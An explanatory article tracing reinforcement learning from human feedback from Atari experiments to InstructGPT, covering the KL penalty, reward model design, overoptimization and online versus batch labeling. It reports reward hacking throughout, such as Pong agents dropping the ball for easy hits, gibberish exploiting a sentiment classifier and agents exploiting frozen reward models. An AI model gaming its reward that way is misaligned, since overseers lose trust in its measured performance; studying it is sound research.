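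1. The agent learned to imitate the recordings. It used a form of deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of every possible action, and an imitation loss pushed the value of the expert's action above the others by a fixed margin.
2. The agent played, and a labeler compared 500 pairs of clips from its play.
3. The reward model trained on these comparisons and scored the recordings, and the agent trained on the recordings again with those scores.
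4. In each of 500 rounds, the agent played 100,000 steps for the model's rewards, the labeler compared more clips, and the reward model trained on all the comparisons so far.

The agent kept training on the recordings, with the imitation loss, until the end. In most runs the labels were synthetic. Some runs also added automatic labels, made by pairing a clip from the agent's early play with a clip from the expert and always marking the expert's as preferred.

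The table gives average scores after 50 million steps with 6,800 synthetic labels. The runs in the last column also used the automatic labels.

| Game | Expert | Comparisons only | Demonstrations and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BeamRider* | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| *Breakout* | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| *Enduro* | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| *Hero* | 71,023 | no figure given | 35,000 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 |
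| *Pong* | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| *Private Eye* | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 |
| *Qbert* | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| *Seaquest* | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |

Without demonstrations, agents made no progress in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. Both games award points so rarely that a randomly exploring agent hardly ever scores, so the synthetic labels are mostly ties and the reward model learns very little from them. A fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single episode, was enough to improve performance in the games that depended on them. In *Qbert*, agents with demonstrations and 1,133 labels did better than agents with six times as many labels and no demonstrations.

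Adding comparisons also beat imitation alone in every game except *Private Eye* according to the paper's results section, but in seven of nine games according to its abstract. In six games, even the smallest number of labels was enough to beat imitation. Comparisons can help because they let agents outperform the expert. In *Pong*, the expert lost by eight points on average, so perfect imitation would have too, but the agents trained with comparisons won by 19. In *Private Eye*, comparisons seriously hurt performance without the automatic labels favoring the expert's play.

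Demonstrations could also hold an agent back. In *Enduro*, the expert played worse than the trained agents, and demonstrations lowered the agents' scores. When the researchers phased out the imitation loss during training, scores improved in *Enduro* but fell in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. Learning from demonstrations was also fragile. In the games that relied on them most, scores dropped to zero when the black box hiding the on-screen score was in a slightly different position in the recordings than in the agent's own games.

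Runs with human labelers usually matched those with synthetic labels, but did clearly worse in *Breakout*, *Pong* and *Montezuma's Revenge*. In 2017, people had helped the *Enduro* agent by rewarding partial progress, but here the same habit misled the agents. The labeler for *Montezuma's Revenge* marked down deaths, which don't lower the game score, and the agent became passive. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, labelers valued hitting the ball above scoring, so an agent could get more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit at the restart. Labelers also made ordinary mistakes in 5% to 10% of labels, which further hurt performance in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

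### How close was this to the language-model recipe?

The order of training is much the same as InstructGPT's. The later PPO-ptx method also keeps old data in training, although it uses pretraining text rather than demonstrations.

A pretrained language model starts with much more ability than the Atari agent, which had to learn to see and to play from a few recordings of one game. GPT-2 could already write English before Ziegler and colleagues collected any labels, and their main summarization models used no demonstrations. Adding "TL;DR:" to the end of a post was enough to get summaries that people could compare. For the style tasks, the researchers first trained the model further on BookCorpus, which taught it to write like a novelist but didn't teach it to write cheerfully. Pretraining helped with text in the same way that demonstrations helped with *Montezuma's Revenge*, by giving the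 policy some behavior worth preferring. The supervised fine-tuning of 2020 and 2022 was done after pretraining and mainly determined the form of the output.

The automatic labels would have worked poorly for summarization. They are correct only if the expert is always better than the agent, but labelers in 2020 often preferred a model's summary to the human-written one.

Training can also damage a pretrained policy. The 2017 researchers worried that their agent would pick up bad habits from an untrained reward model, but it had no pretrained skills to lose. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* explains that if the policy and the value function share a network, early updates to the value function can partly destroy what the policy learned in pretraining. The 2020 models therefore used two separate networks.

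### A penalty for moving away

The main protection is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In place of the reward model's score r, the policy receives

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

This is the first term of InstructGPT's objective, with the same symbols. The reward falls when the policy π makes a response more likely than it was under the frozen reference model π_ref, and β scales the reduction. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model.

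The best possible policy under this reward has a simple form. For a single prompt, the policy's average reward is

J(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ].

Now define a candidate policy

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into J makes the reference probabilities cancel:

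J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π*).

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So J is highest when π equals π*. The optimal policy is the reference model's distribution with each probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with reference probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and rewards of 0, 1 and 3. With β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 20.1, and the products are 0.70, 0.68 and 1.00. Dividing by their sum, 2.38, gives probabilities of about 0.29, 0.29 and 0.42. The best response is now the most common, but the other two together still make up more than half of the output.

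A policy that always gave the third response would earn a higher score from the reward model, but the penalty would use up almost all of it:

| Policy (β = 1) | Average score | KL divergence | Score minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Optimal policy | 1.55 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Always the third response | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 |

With β = 0.25, the multipliers become 1, 55 and about 163,000, and the third response gets over 99% of the probability. A lower β makes the policy follow the reward model more closely, even where the reward model is wrong.

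PPO only approximates this optimum. For the sentiment task with synthetic labels, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimal policy by sampling many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by exp(r/β). After two million training continuations, the trained policy was still well short of the estimated optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap.

### Where the penalty came from

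Ziegler and colleagues took the idea from two papers led by Natasha Jaques. In *Sequence Tutor* (2016), Jaques, Gu and colleagues trained a network on existing melodies and then used reinforcement learning to make it follow rules of music theory. They kept a fixed copy of the trained network and penalized the new policy for departing from it. The general method, KL control, is older and comes from control theory.

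Earlier work on text had also started reinforcement learning from a pretrained network, but only because learning from scratch was too hard. During reinforcement learning, nothing stopped the policy from overwriting what it had learned from data. Jaques and colleagues wanted to keep that knowledge because they did not trust their reward, which was based on rules of music theory. Such rules can catch some faults in a melody, but they do not define a good one. Listeners rated the resulting melodies as more pleasing than the pretrained network's. On a second task, writing out the structures of drug-like molecules, the method raised the share of valid ones.

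A simpler version of their reward added log π_ref but not −log π. The best policy under that version is deterministic, because always choosing the highest-valued note earns the most reward. The −log π term rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied.

In the second paper, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) trained chatbots on recorded conversations, with a reward based on signs that the human partner had responded well. Models with KL control wrote plausible sentences and became more polite and cheerful, and people rated them significantly higher than models without it.

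Ziegler and colleagues changed the source of the reward to a model trained on explicit comparisons, and they replaced Q-learning with PPO. They gave three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the output varied, and it keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model gives valid scores. In the style tasks, it was also part of the task, because labelers judged only the style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep continuations coherent and on topic.

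### Adjusting the penalty during training

With a fixed β, two runs that differed only in their random seed could end up at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. For the style tasks, the researchers therefore chose the distance and let a controller set β. After each measurement, it computes

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2,

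and multiplies β by 1 + 0.1e.

The target KL divergence for the sentiment task was 10 nats (nats are the unit when logarithms are natural). If the policy has drifted to 15 nats, the raw error is 0.5, which the limit cuts to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. At 9 nats, the error is −0.1 and β falls by 1%. Because of the limit, β needs at least 35 updates to double, so one odd measurement cannot destabilize training.

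At 10 nats, a typical continuation is about 22,000 times as likely as before. Over 24 tokens, that is about 0.42 nats per token, so the policy is on average only about 1.5 times as likely as the reference model to choose each token it writes. The descriptiveness task had a target of 6 nats. For summaries, the researchers used a fixed β of 0.1 on news articles and 0.03 on Reddit posts.

### Training without the penalty

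Ziegler and colleagues also removed the penalty and trained a model against the sentiment classifier they used for synthetic labels. For every prompt, the model produced the same string, which included "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier gave such text an average score of 8, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability that a review is positive.

The next experiment added an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output without reference to any earlier model. The text did vary more, but it was still gibberish, with strings such as "Love this ride instantly" in the middle of unrelated words. The formula for the optimal policy explains this result, because it shows that an entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty whose reference model picks every token uniformly at random. The 2017 agents used such a bonus to keep exploring, which made sense because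 they had no better starting point. For a pretrained language model, the bonus does nothing to preserve what the model has already learned.

The sign-flip bug of the same project is the opposite case, in which the penalty worked and the reward did not. Flipping the sign of the whole modified reward would give −r + β log(π/π_ref), which pays the policy for leaving the reference model and produces nonsense. But the faulty code flipped the penalty's sign as well, leaving

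−r − β log(π/π_ref).

This is the normal objective with the sign of the reward reversed. Its optimum is proportional to π_ref × exp(−r/β), so the policy still writes text that is plausible under the reference model, but favors whatever the reward model rates lowest. In the three-response example with β = 1, the response with a reward of 0 would rise from 70% to 88%, and the one with a reward of 3 would fall from 5% to 0.3%. In the real run, the policy favored sexually explicit text. The penalty keeps the text fluent but does not correct a bad goal. The researchers suggested letting any labeler halt a run that was going wrong, just as any worker at a Toyota factory can pull a cord to stop the production line.

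### Does reinforcement learning add new behavior?

If the starting policy already writes usable text, training may mostly change how often it writes each kind of text. The fine-tuned GPT-2's copying in 2019 fits this reading, because the untuned model already copied sentences occasionally. People's preference for the smallest InstructGPT over a far more capable GPT-3 fits it too.

Under the formula for the optimal policy, a response with a reference probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger result in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can raise or lower a response's probability by at most a factor of exp(1/β) relative to the reference model.

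With β = 1, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's probability relative to another's by 2.7, so the reference model still restricts the policy. With the β = 0.03 used for Reddit summaries, the factor is about 300 trillion. At that setting, a response a million times rarer than another under the reference model needs a reward only 0.41 higher to become equally common, which is less than half a standard deviation of the rewards in that study. Language models also give almost every string some tiny probability, so the formula rules out very little. The practical limit is whether the policy produces the response during training, so that the reward model can score it.

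The most direct tests come from mathematics, where many researchers now use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a program checks the final answer, and no human preferences are involved. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) found that trained models beat their base models when k was small, but the base models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. If training had taught the models solutions that their base models could not find, the trained models should have stayed ahead however many attempts both got.

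One objection is that a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, and hundreds of attempts give it many chances to do so. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore proposes CoT-Pass@K, a measure that accounts for the chain of reasoning, and concludes that training does promote correct reasoning.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on small steps the model can already do produces long solutions that the base model lacked. This is plausible because accuracy on each step compounds. If a proof needs ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it completes the proof about once in a thousand attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but a hundred samples from it would probably not include a complete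 proof. Part of the dispute is therefore about how rare a behavior must be in the base model to count as new when it appears after training.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a 4-billion-parameter base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning on 120 problems from the AIME, a hard American high-school mathematics contest. Training raised the single-attempt success rate from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model generate answers, but used the trained model's choice whenever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. This happened at about 4% of positions and raised the base model's success rate to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain from training (95% interval: 77% to 109%).

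The trained model almost always began with the word "Alright". Forcing the base model to start with that word alone raised its success rate to 13.2%. Most of the remaining improvement came from later tokens. Keeping the opening but inserting the base model's most likely token where the two models differed gave a success rate of only 14.7%.

This can be read as supporting reweighting, because the base model wrote 96% of the text. But a few tokens can redirect everything that follows, and the mixed responses were nearly twice as long as the base model's own. Zhang and colleagues also tried sharpening the base model's distribution, which makes its likely responses even more likely without using a reward. This helped on easier problems but gave no consistent gain on the AIME, so training does more than sharpen the distribution. That is still consistent with reweighting by reward, because the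 formula raises the probability of responses that score well even if the base model rarely wrote them.

For language models, the better-supported view is that reinforcement learning mostly selects and combines abilities from pretraining, which can turn rare successes into common ones. The evidence carries over to human preferences only in part, because "solved in k attempts" has no clear meaning for a task like writing a story.

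### When can the penalty be weakened or dropped?

A weaker penalty lets the policy reach a higher reward, and a stronger one keeps its text more natural. Ziegler and colleagues saw this trade-off in the sentiment task, and InstructGPT's researchers saw it again when they raised β.

Yue and colleagues describe the penalty as optional in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where one of the original reasons for it is much weaker. A reward model becomes unreliable on text unlike its training data, but a program that compares a final answer with the correct one works equally well on unusual text. Such a program would give no reward to the string of repeated words that fooled the sentiment classifier.

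Keeping output varied is still a concern. In 16 responses to the same AIME problem, Zhang and colleagues' base model produced an average of 15.6 different openings, while the trained model produced only 3.2. A mixture of the two models kept more variety and solved 67.5% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. This suggests that losing variety can reduce the number of problems solved over many attempts, but Zhang and colleagues did not vary the KL penalty, so their experiment does not show how much of that loss a penalty would prevent.

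There is also a theoretical argument for keeping the KL penalty. An agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* has to search for rewards it has never seen, and algorithms for such problems often add a bonus for exploring uncertain options. Wu and colleagues prove that a learner with a KL penalty doesn't need this bonus. The optimal policy's probability for any response stays within a fixed ratio of the reference model's, so ordinary samples already cover the responses it needs to learn about. Their bound on the total loss from imperfect choices grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, while an earlier bound for the same general type of preferences grew with the square root. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million multiplies the square root by 10 but the logarithm by only 1.5. However, the new bound also contains the factor exp(1/β), which is so large at the small values of β used for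 summaries that the bound is too loose to be of much use.

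## What does building the reward model on a language model change?

From 2019 on, the reward model also started from pretrained weights and was thousands of times larger than the one used for Atari games.

### From a small image network to a copy of GPT-2

For Atari, Christiano and colleagues' reward model was a convolutional network, which scans an image for local patterns. Its input was the last four screen images, each reduced to 84 by 84 gray pixels. These passed through four convolutional layers with 16 filters each, then a layer of 64 units, and a single output gave the reward for that step. All the network's parameters started at random values, and there were about 65,000 of them if the convolutions used no padding at the edges of the image. For the robot tasks, the network had only two layers of 64 units.

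Ziegler and colleagues built their reward model from a copy of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, about 12,000 times as many as the Atari reward model. GPT-2 converts the text so far into a list of numbers, its final embedding, and its last layer turns this list into a probability for every possible next token. The researchers replaced that layer with one that outputs a single score, a weighted sum of the embedding's 1,280 numbers. Only the new layer's weights, about 1,280 of them, start at random. The layers below start with their pretrained weights, and training on comparisons adjusts the whole network.

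### Why can a few thousand comparisons teach a judgment about meaning?

A choice among four responses carries at most two bits of information. The 5,000 labels that were enough for the style tasks therefore contain at most 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes, about as much as 200 words of plain text. A reward model could not learn both English and what makes a story happy from so little data.

Pretraining has already taught the model English. To predict the next word in a story, a network has to keep track of the story's mood, since "wept" is more likely after a funeral than "giggled". If the embedding reflects mood consistently, training on the comparisons only has to find weights that pick it out. The Atari reward model had to learn both what an enemy ship looks like and that shooting one is good from the same few thousand labels.

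This account also explains why a network with 774 million parameters could learn from so few labels without memorizing them. It started close to a good solution, so its weights did not have to change much.

### Pretraining had not helped in Atari

An earlier attempt to give the reward model a head start had brought little. Ibarz and colleagues reasoned in 2018 that an Atari reward model and its policy both have to learn to see from scratch and probably need many of the same visual features. They tried several ways to save the reward model some of that work:

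- They built it on convolutional layers pretrained on CIFAR, a collection of small photographs, and also tried layers with random weights. These experiments made slightly better use of the labels in a few games.
- They let the reward model and the policy share weights, or copied weights from the policy to the reward model. Both made training unstable.
- They used unlabeled game images for semi-supervised training, which hardly reduced the number of labels needed and made training less stable.

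The researchers listed these attempts in an appendix on unsuccessful ideas and gave no scores. Pretraining on CIFAR probably helped little partly because its photographs of animals and vehicles have little in common with Atari screens. A network can learn to detect edges from them, but not that a key in *Montezuma's Revenge* opens a door. GPT-2's pretraining was much closer to its later task because the reward model had to judge the same kind of English text that the network had learned to predict. The Atari result is therefore weak evidence against pretraining in general, but it shows that pretrained weights are not useful for every reward model.

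### Why the reward model and the policy stayed separate

In 2019, the policy and the reward model started as copies of the same language model, so sharing one network between them looked attractive again. The network could have had two outputs, one for the next token and one for the score, and would have had to process each text only once. Ziegler and colleagues hoped that training on both tasks would improve the reward model and keep it strong enough that the policy could not exploit it.

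"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" reports several failed attempts to share weights between the reward model and the policy. The problem was an imbalance in the data. The reward model had at most 60,000 labels, while the policy trained on 2 million responses, about 33 for every label. With one pass through the labels, the policy's training would dominate the shared weights. Keeping the reward model accurate would take many passes, which would make it overfit. The Atari experiments also failed when networks shared weights, but Ibarz and colleagues reported instability and did not identify the cause, so the two failures may be largely unrelated.

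Starting two networks from the same weights and then training them separately avoids this problem. All three language-model papers did a version of this:

| | Policy starts from | Reward model starts from | Value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019: style and summaries | GPT-2, trained further on books for the style tasks | The same model as the policy | Shares the policy's network |
| 2020: summaries | The supervised model | The supervised model | Separate, starts from the reward model |
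| 2022: InstructGPT | A supervised model | A 6-billion-parameter GPT-3, trained further on public language tasks | Separate, starts from the reward model |

In 2020, researchers initialized the reward model from the supervised model, which had been trained on many Reddit posts and their summaries. They then initialized the value function with a copy of the trained reward model. This makes sense because the value function has to predict the score that the reward model will give the complete summary.

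InstructGPT's reward model started from a version of GPT-3 that had been fine-tuned on public language tasks, including question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Ouyang and colleagues say they chose this starting point mostly for historical reasons, and that starting from plain GPT-3 or from the supervised model gave similar results.

### A 6-billion-parameter judge for a 175-billion-parameter policy

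The 2020 reward models were as large as the policies they trained, but InstructGPT's largest policy was 29 times the size of its reward model. Ouyang and colleagues had also trained reward models with 175 billion parameters and thought these might predict labelers' choices better. But training these models was less stable, which made them a poor starting point for the value function. PPO would also have needed far more compute with them, because the reward model scores every response and the value function, which is the same size, trains alongside the policy.

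In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter reward models trained stably at a wide range of learning rates and led to equally good policies. Judging a response is often easier than writing one, so a smaller network can plausibly do it. But the paper gives no figures for the comparison and does not address answers that only the larger model could check, such as a long technical argument.

### What do more labels and larger models add?

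For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on held-out judgments by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. It would have taken about three times as many comparisons to match the gain from doubling the model size (1.8 / 1.1 ≈ 1.6 doublings, and 2^1.6 ≈ 3).

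At these rates, accuracy rises by about 3 points with eight times as many labels and 11 points with a model 81 times larger, the full ranges tested. This fits the idea that training on comparisons mainly uses what the network already learned in pretraining, because larger models were more accurate with the same number of comparisons. Trained on all the data, the 6.7-billion-parameter model was nearly as accurate as a single human labeler.

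The trend can't continue forever, because disagreement among labelers limits how accurate a reward model can be. Going from 6 to 175 billion parameters is almost five doublings, which would add nearly nine points of accuracy at the 2020 rate, but nobody had measured the rate beyond 13 billion.

### Sensitive to meaning, but also to length

To test whether the reward models responded to meaning, the 2020 researchers had labelers improve existing summaries with small edits. Other labelers compared the two versions without knowing which was edited. The researchers also made pairs of summaries by hand, with one clearly meant to be better. The table shows how often the reward models scored the better version higher and how often people chose it.

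| The better version, compared with the worse one | 1.3-billion reward model | 6.7-billion reward model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited summary, all edits | 81.2% | 83.7% | 85.6% |
| Edited summary, when the edit made it longer | 86.8% | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| Edited summary, when the edit made it shorter | 63.6% | 66.0% | 76.2% |
| Summary with the right roles, against one with the roles reversed | 93.1% | 97.4% | not tested |
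| First three sentences of the post, against the same sentences shuffled | 68.1% | 75.5% | not tested |
| The post's title, against the title written twice | 84.6% | 58.4% | not tested |
| Summary of an embarrassing story, against the same summary plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% | not tested |

(The paper's main text gives slightly different figures for the edits and the reversed roles.)

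The result for reversed roles is the clearest sign that the models had learned more than which words belong in a good summary. "She left him" and "he left her" use nearly the same words, but only one is true of a given post. Small changes in wording could matter too. When a labeler changed the person the writer was pining for from "a guy" to "my ex" in one summary, the score rose by 0.69, which under the Bradley–Terry formula predicts a two-to-one preference for the edited version. The models also made mistakes, such as lowering the score by 0.64 after an edit meant to improve a summary about a friend who smashed the writer's phone.

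The reward models were biased toward longer summaries. The larger model preferred the improved version of a summary as often as people did when the improvement made it longer, but 10 percentage points less often than people did when the improvement made it shorter. People also preferred the improved version more often when it was longer, so the quality of the edits may explain part of the model's tendency.

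The last row probably reflects the training data. About two-thirds of the posts came from relationship forums, where a good summary often ends with the writer's question. The smaller reward model gave a higher score to the question even in a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody had asked for advice. The larger model mostly avoided this mistake but was much worse at penalizing a repeated title.

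The reward models also worked on texts unlike their training data. They were trained only on comparisons of Reddit summaries, but on summaries of news articles the larger one agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as two labelers agreed with each other (66.9%).

### What happens when a policy trains too hard against the reward model?

A reward model can predict people's choices well on ordinary summaries and still be a bad training target, because the policy can also earn higher reward from the reward model's errors. As good summaries become harder to improve, more of the remaining gain in reward comes from these errors, a problem called over-optimization.

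"Learning to summarize from human feedback" (2020) measured overoptimization by training policies against an earlier reward model with different KL penalties and asking labelers to compare the results with the reference summaries. With light training, the summaries improved. As the policies moved further from the supervised model, labelers' preference for their summaries leveled off and then fell, although the reward model still predicted an improvement. Eventually, the reward model's predictions were anticorrelated with the labelers' preferences.

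A policy's distance from the supervised model is sensitive to the strength of the KL penalty. Policies trained against that earlier reward model with coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 ended up 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats away, so halving the coefficient made the distance five times as large. The final policies stayed at 14 and 18 nats, but the researchers pushed one policy to about 250 nats to see what extreme optimization does.

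Automatic measures such as ROUGE can fail in the same way, and sooner. The researchers tested this with best-of-n sampling, which needs no further training of the policy. The supervised model writes n summaries, and the one with the highest score is kept. Selecting by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries earlier, and at a much lower quality, than selecting by any of the reward models.

Best-of-n also shows that KL divergence alone does not measure how strongly a policy has exploited a reward model. Its distance from the supervised model is

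KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which is only 5.2 nats for the best of 512 summaries. At the same average reward, labelers found best-of-n and PPO summaries about equally good, but the PPO policy had moved further away. PPO spends some of its distance on changes that don't affect the score.

### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's formulas

Asking people to judge hundreds of policies would cost too much, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2022) replaced human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, which they used to generate 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons, optimized policies against the proxies, and used the gold model to measure the true result.

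They found that the gold score depends on d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain G over the starting policy follows

G(d) = d × (a − b × d) for best-of-n, and

G(d) = d × (a − b × log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficient a describes how fast the score rises at first, and b describes how strongly over-optimization lowers it. Each method has its own values of a and b. For reinforcement learning, the slope of the curve is a − b − b log d, so the gold score peaks where log d = a/b − 1.

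Take made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.4. The peak is at log d = 1.5, so d is about 4.5 and the KL divergence about 20 nats:

| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.52 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| 150 | 12.2 | −0.03 |

A policy stopped at 5 nats has 85% of the maximum gain. At 100 nats it has lost more than half of that gain, and at 150 nats it is no better than the model it started from. The proxy's score can keep rising throughout, so someone who watches only that score would not notice the decline.

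Larger proxies had a smaller b, while a could be kept the same for all sizes. In the example, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 to 41 nats and raises the greatest gain by a quarter, from 1.79 to 2.24, so a modest improvement in the reward model allows much more training. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

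Gao and colleagues also tested a larger policy. It gained less from optimization because it started out better, but it did not over-optimize more. This is reassuring for InstructGPT, which combined a large policy with a small reward model, although the larger policy Gao and colleagues tested had only 6 billion parameters.

A stronger KL penalty did not raise the gold score that a policy reached at a given distance, and had about the same effect as stopping training early. This goes against the view that the penalty guides the policy toward better responses, but the researchers cautioned that the result might depend on their training settings. The gold model is also a language model, trained much like the proxies, and probably shares some of their biases. If they all overrate long answers, extra length raises the gold score as though it were a real improvement. Human judges might therefore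 see quality fall earlier than these curves predict.

### Harder benchmarks, and reward models that write out their reasoning

Researchers now compare reward models on shared benchmarks. *RewardBench 2* (2025), by Saumya Malik, Valentina Pyatkin and colleagues, mostly tests whether a reward model scores the one good response to a prompt above three worse ones, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The tests include factual accuracy, following exact instructions, mathematics and safety. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the first version, which had become too easy.

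Reward models that scored higher on the benchmark also did better in best-of-n sampling, but the score was a less reliable guide to PPO results. A high-scoring reward model could still train a poor policy if the two came from different base models. This supports the older practice of starting both from the same model or the same family. It also shows a limit of such benchmarks, which test a reward model on a fixed set of responses, while a policy in training keeps producing new ones that may exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

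Some reward models do without the new final layer, so they can still generate text. They write an assessment of the responses, then give a verdict in words or numbers. In *RM-R1* (2025), Xiusi Chen, Gaotang Li and colleagues train such a model in two steps. It first learns to imitate assessments written by stronger models, and then reinforcement learning rewards it for verdicts that match the known preference. For a chat question, the model writes criteria and applies them to both responses. For a mathematics problem, it first works out its own solution. On average across three benchmarks, these models outperformed much larger ones by up to 4.9%.

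Reasoning helps a reward model most when it can't check an answer in a single pass through the network. Its assessments of the same response can also differ, so a system can sample many and combine them. Zijun Liu, Peiyi Wang and colleagues found in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) that combining assessments improves accuracy, so developers can get better judgments by using more computing on each one, without training a larger reward model.

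Writing out reasoning makes a reward model slower. If InstructGPT's reward model had written 500 tokens about each of the roughly 256,000 responses in PPO training, instead of producing one number, it would have generated 128 million tokens. Written reasoning may make some errors easier for people to spot. However, higher benchmark accuracy does not show that a policy would have fewer errors to exploit.

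## Why did batch labeling replace online labeling, and what did it cost?

A policy in training keeps producing behavior that its reward model has not been trained on. In online labeling, people label this behavior as it appears, which keeps the reward model up to date. In batch labeling, they label it in large rounds and leave the reward model unchanged while the policy trains. In one-time labeling, they label only the starting policy's behavior.

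The game experiments favored online labeling. Christiano and colleagues concluded in 2017 that human feedback has to be "intertwined" with reinforcement learning. A year later, Ibarz and colleagues found that agents persistently exploited the reward model's errors only when the researchers froze it. Yet OpenAI froze the reward model during each round of its 2020 summarization work, and the results were much better than in 2019, when people labeled throughout training.

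### Endless rallies in *Pong*

Christiano and colleagues tested the value of online labeling by collecting all the synthetic labels at the beginning of training, when the agents still moved at random. The agents performed poorly. In *Pong*, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and they repeated the same returns in rallies that could go on forever.

Random play probably explains this. An agent that moves its paddle at random misses most balls and rarely wins a point, so nearly all the informative labels are about losing. The reward model learns that missing the ball is bad but learns little about getting it past the opponent, so it scores an endless rally as nearly perfect play.

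A program that knew the true score had made these labels without error, so more careful labelers would not have helped. The problem was that the labels came from situations that a better player rarely meets. Online labeling supplies comparisons from new situations as the agent reaches them. The 2017 system also dropped older Atari labels from training so that the newest ones would have enough weight when the agent's behavior changed.

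### A good reward model, frozen

Ibarz and colleagues tested a much better reward model. For each of their nine games, they froze the reward model from the most successful run and used it to train a new agent from scratch for 50 million steps. Each of these reward models had learned from labels spread over the original agent's whole training.

The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model had trained alongside them, even though its rewards were informative from the first step, which could have helped it learn faster. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, it did much worse. The agent found behavior that the reward model wrongly scored highly, and the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed.

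A likely reason is that the labels in the original run had corrected the errors that the first agent happened to find. A second agent explores differently and finds other errors, and with a frozen reward model nobody can correct them. With online labeling, people can reject a new exploit once it appears often enough in the clips. Ibarz and colleagues compare this to adversarial training, in which a network learns from examples chosen to fool it. Even with online labeling, they saw scores drop temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors.

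Freezing the reward model caused severe damage in only three of the nine Atari games, all of them hard to explore, so it is risky but does not always fail.

### Did online labeling help with text?

Ziegler and colleagues also began with online labeling, because they expected a reward model trained on the original GPT-2's text to become unreliable as the policy moved away from it. They decided in advance how many labels the system needed before the policy wrote its nth response:

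l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) × [1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²].

Here N₀ is the number of labels collected before reinforcement learning starts, N is the final number, and 2,000,000 is the number of responses in the whole run. If N₀ is 10,000 and N is 60,000, the system needs about 31,900 labels after a quarter of the run, 47,500 after half and 56,900 after three quarters. Like the 2017 schedule, this one puts most of the labeling early but leaves some for the later policy. Setting N₀ equal to N gives one-time labeling.

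If the labelers fell behind schedule, training paused. The system kept at least 1,000 requests waiting so that they wouldn't run out of work. It trained the reward model once before reinforcement learning and 19 more times during the run, at equal intervals in the number of labels. Some requests also mixed two responses from the original model with two from the current policy, so the researchers could track how often people preferred the current policy during training.

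To see whether this was worthwhile, they compared policies trained with online labels to policies trained with one-time labels. The table shows how often labelers preferred each.

| Task and number of labels | Online labeling | One-time labeling |
|---|---|---|
| Positive continuations, 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Descriptive continuations, 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Reddit summaries, 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| News summaries, 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

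Online labeling made no clear difference on style tasks but seemed to help with summaries. The researchers also noticed that the Reddit model trained on a single batch of labels often wrote inaccurate summaries.

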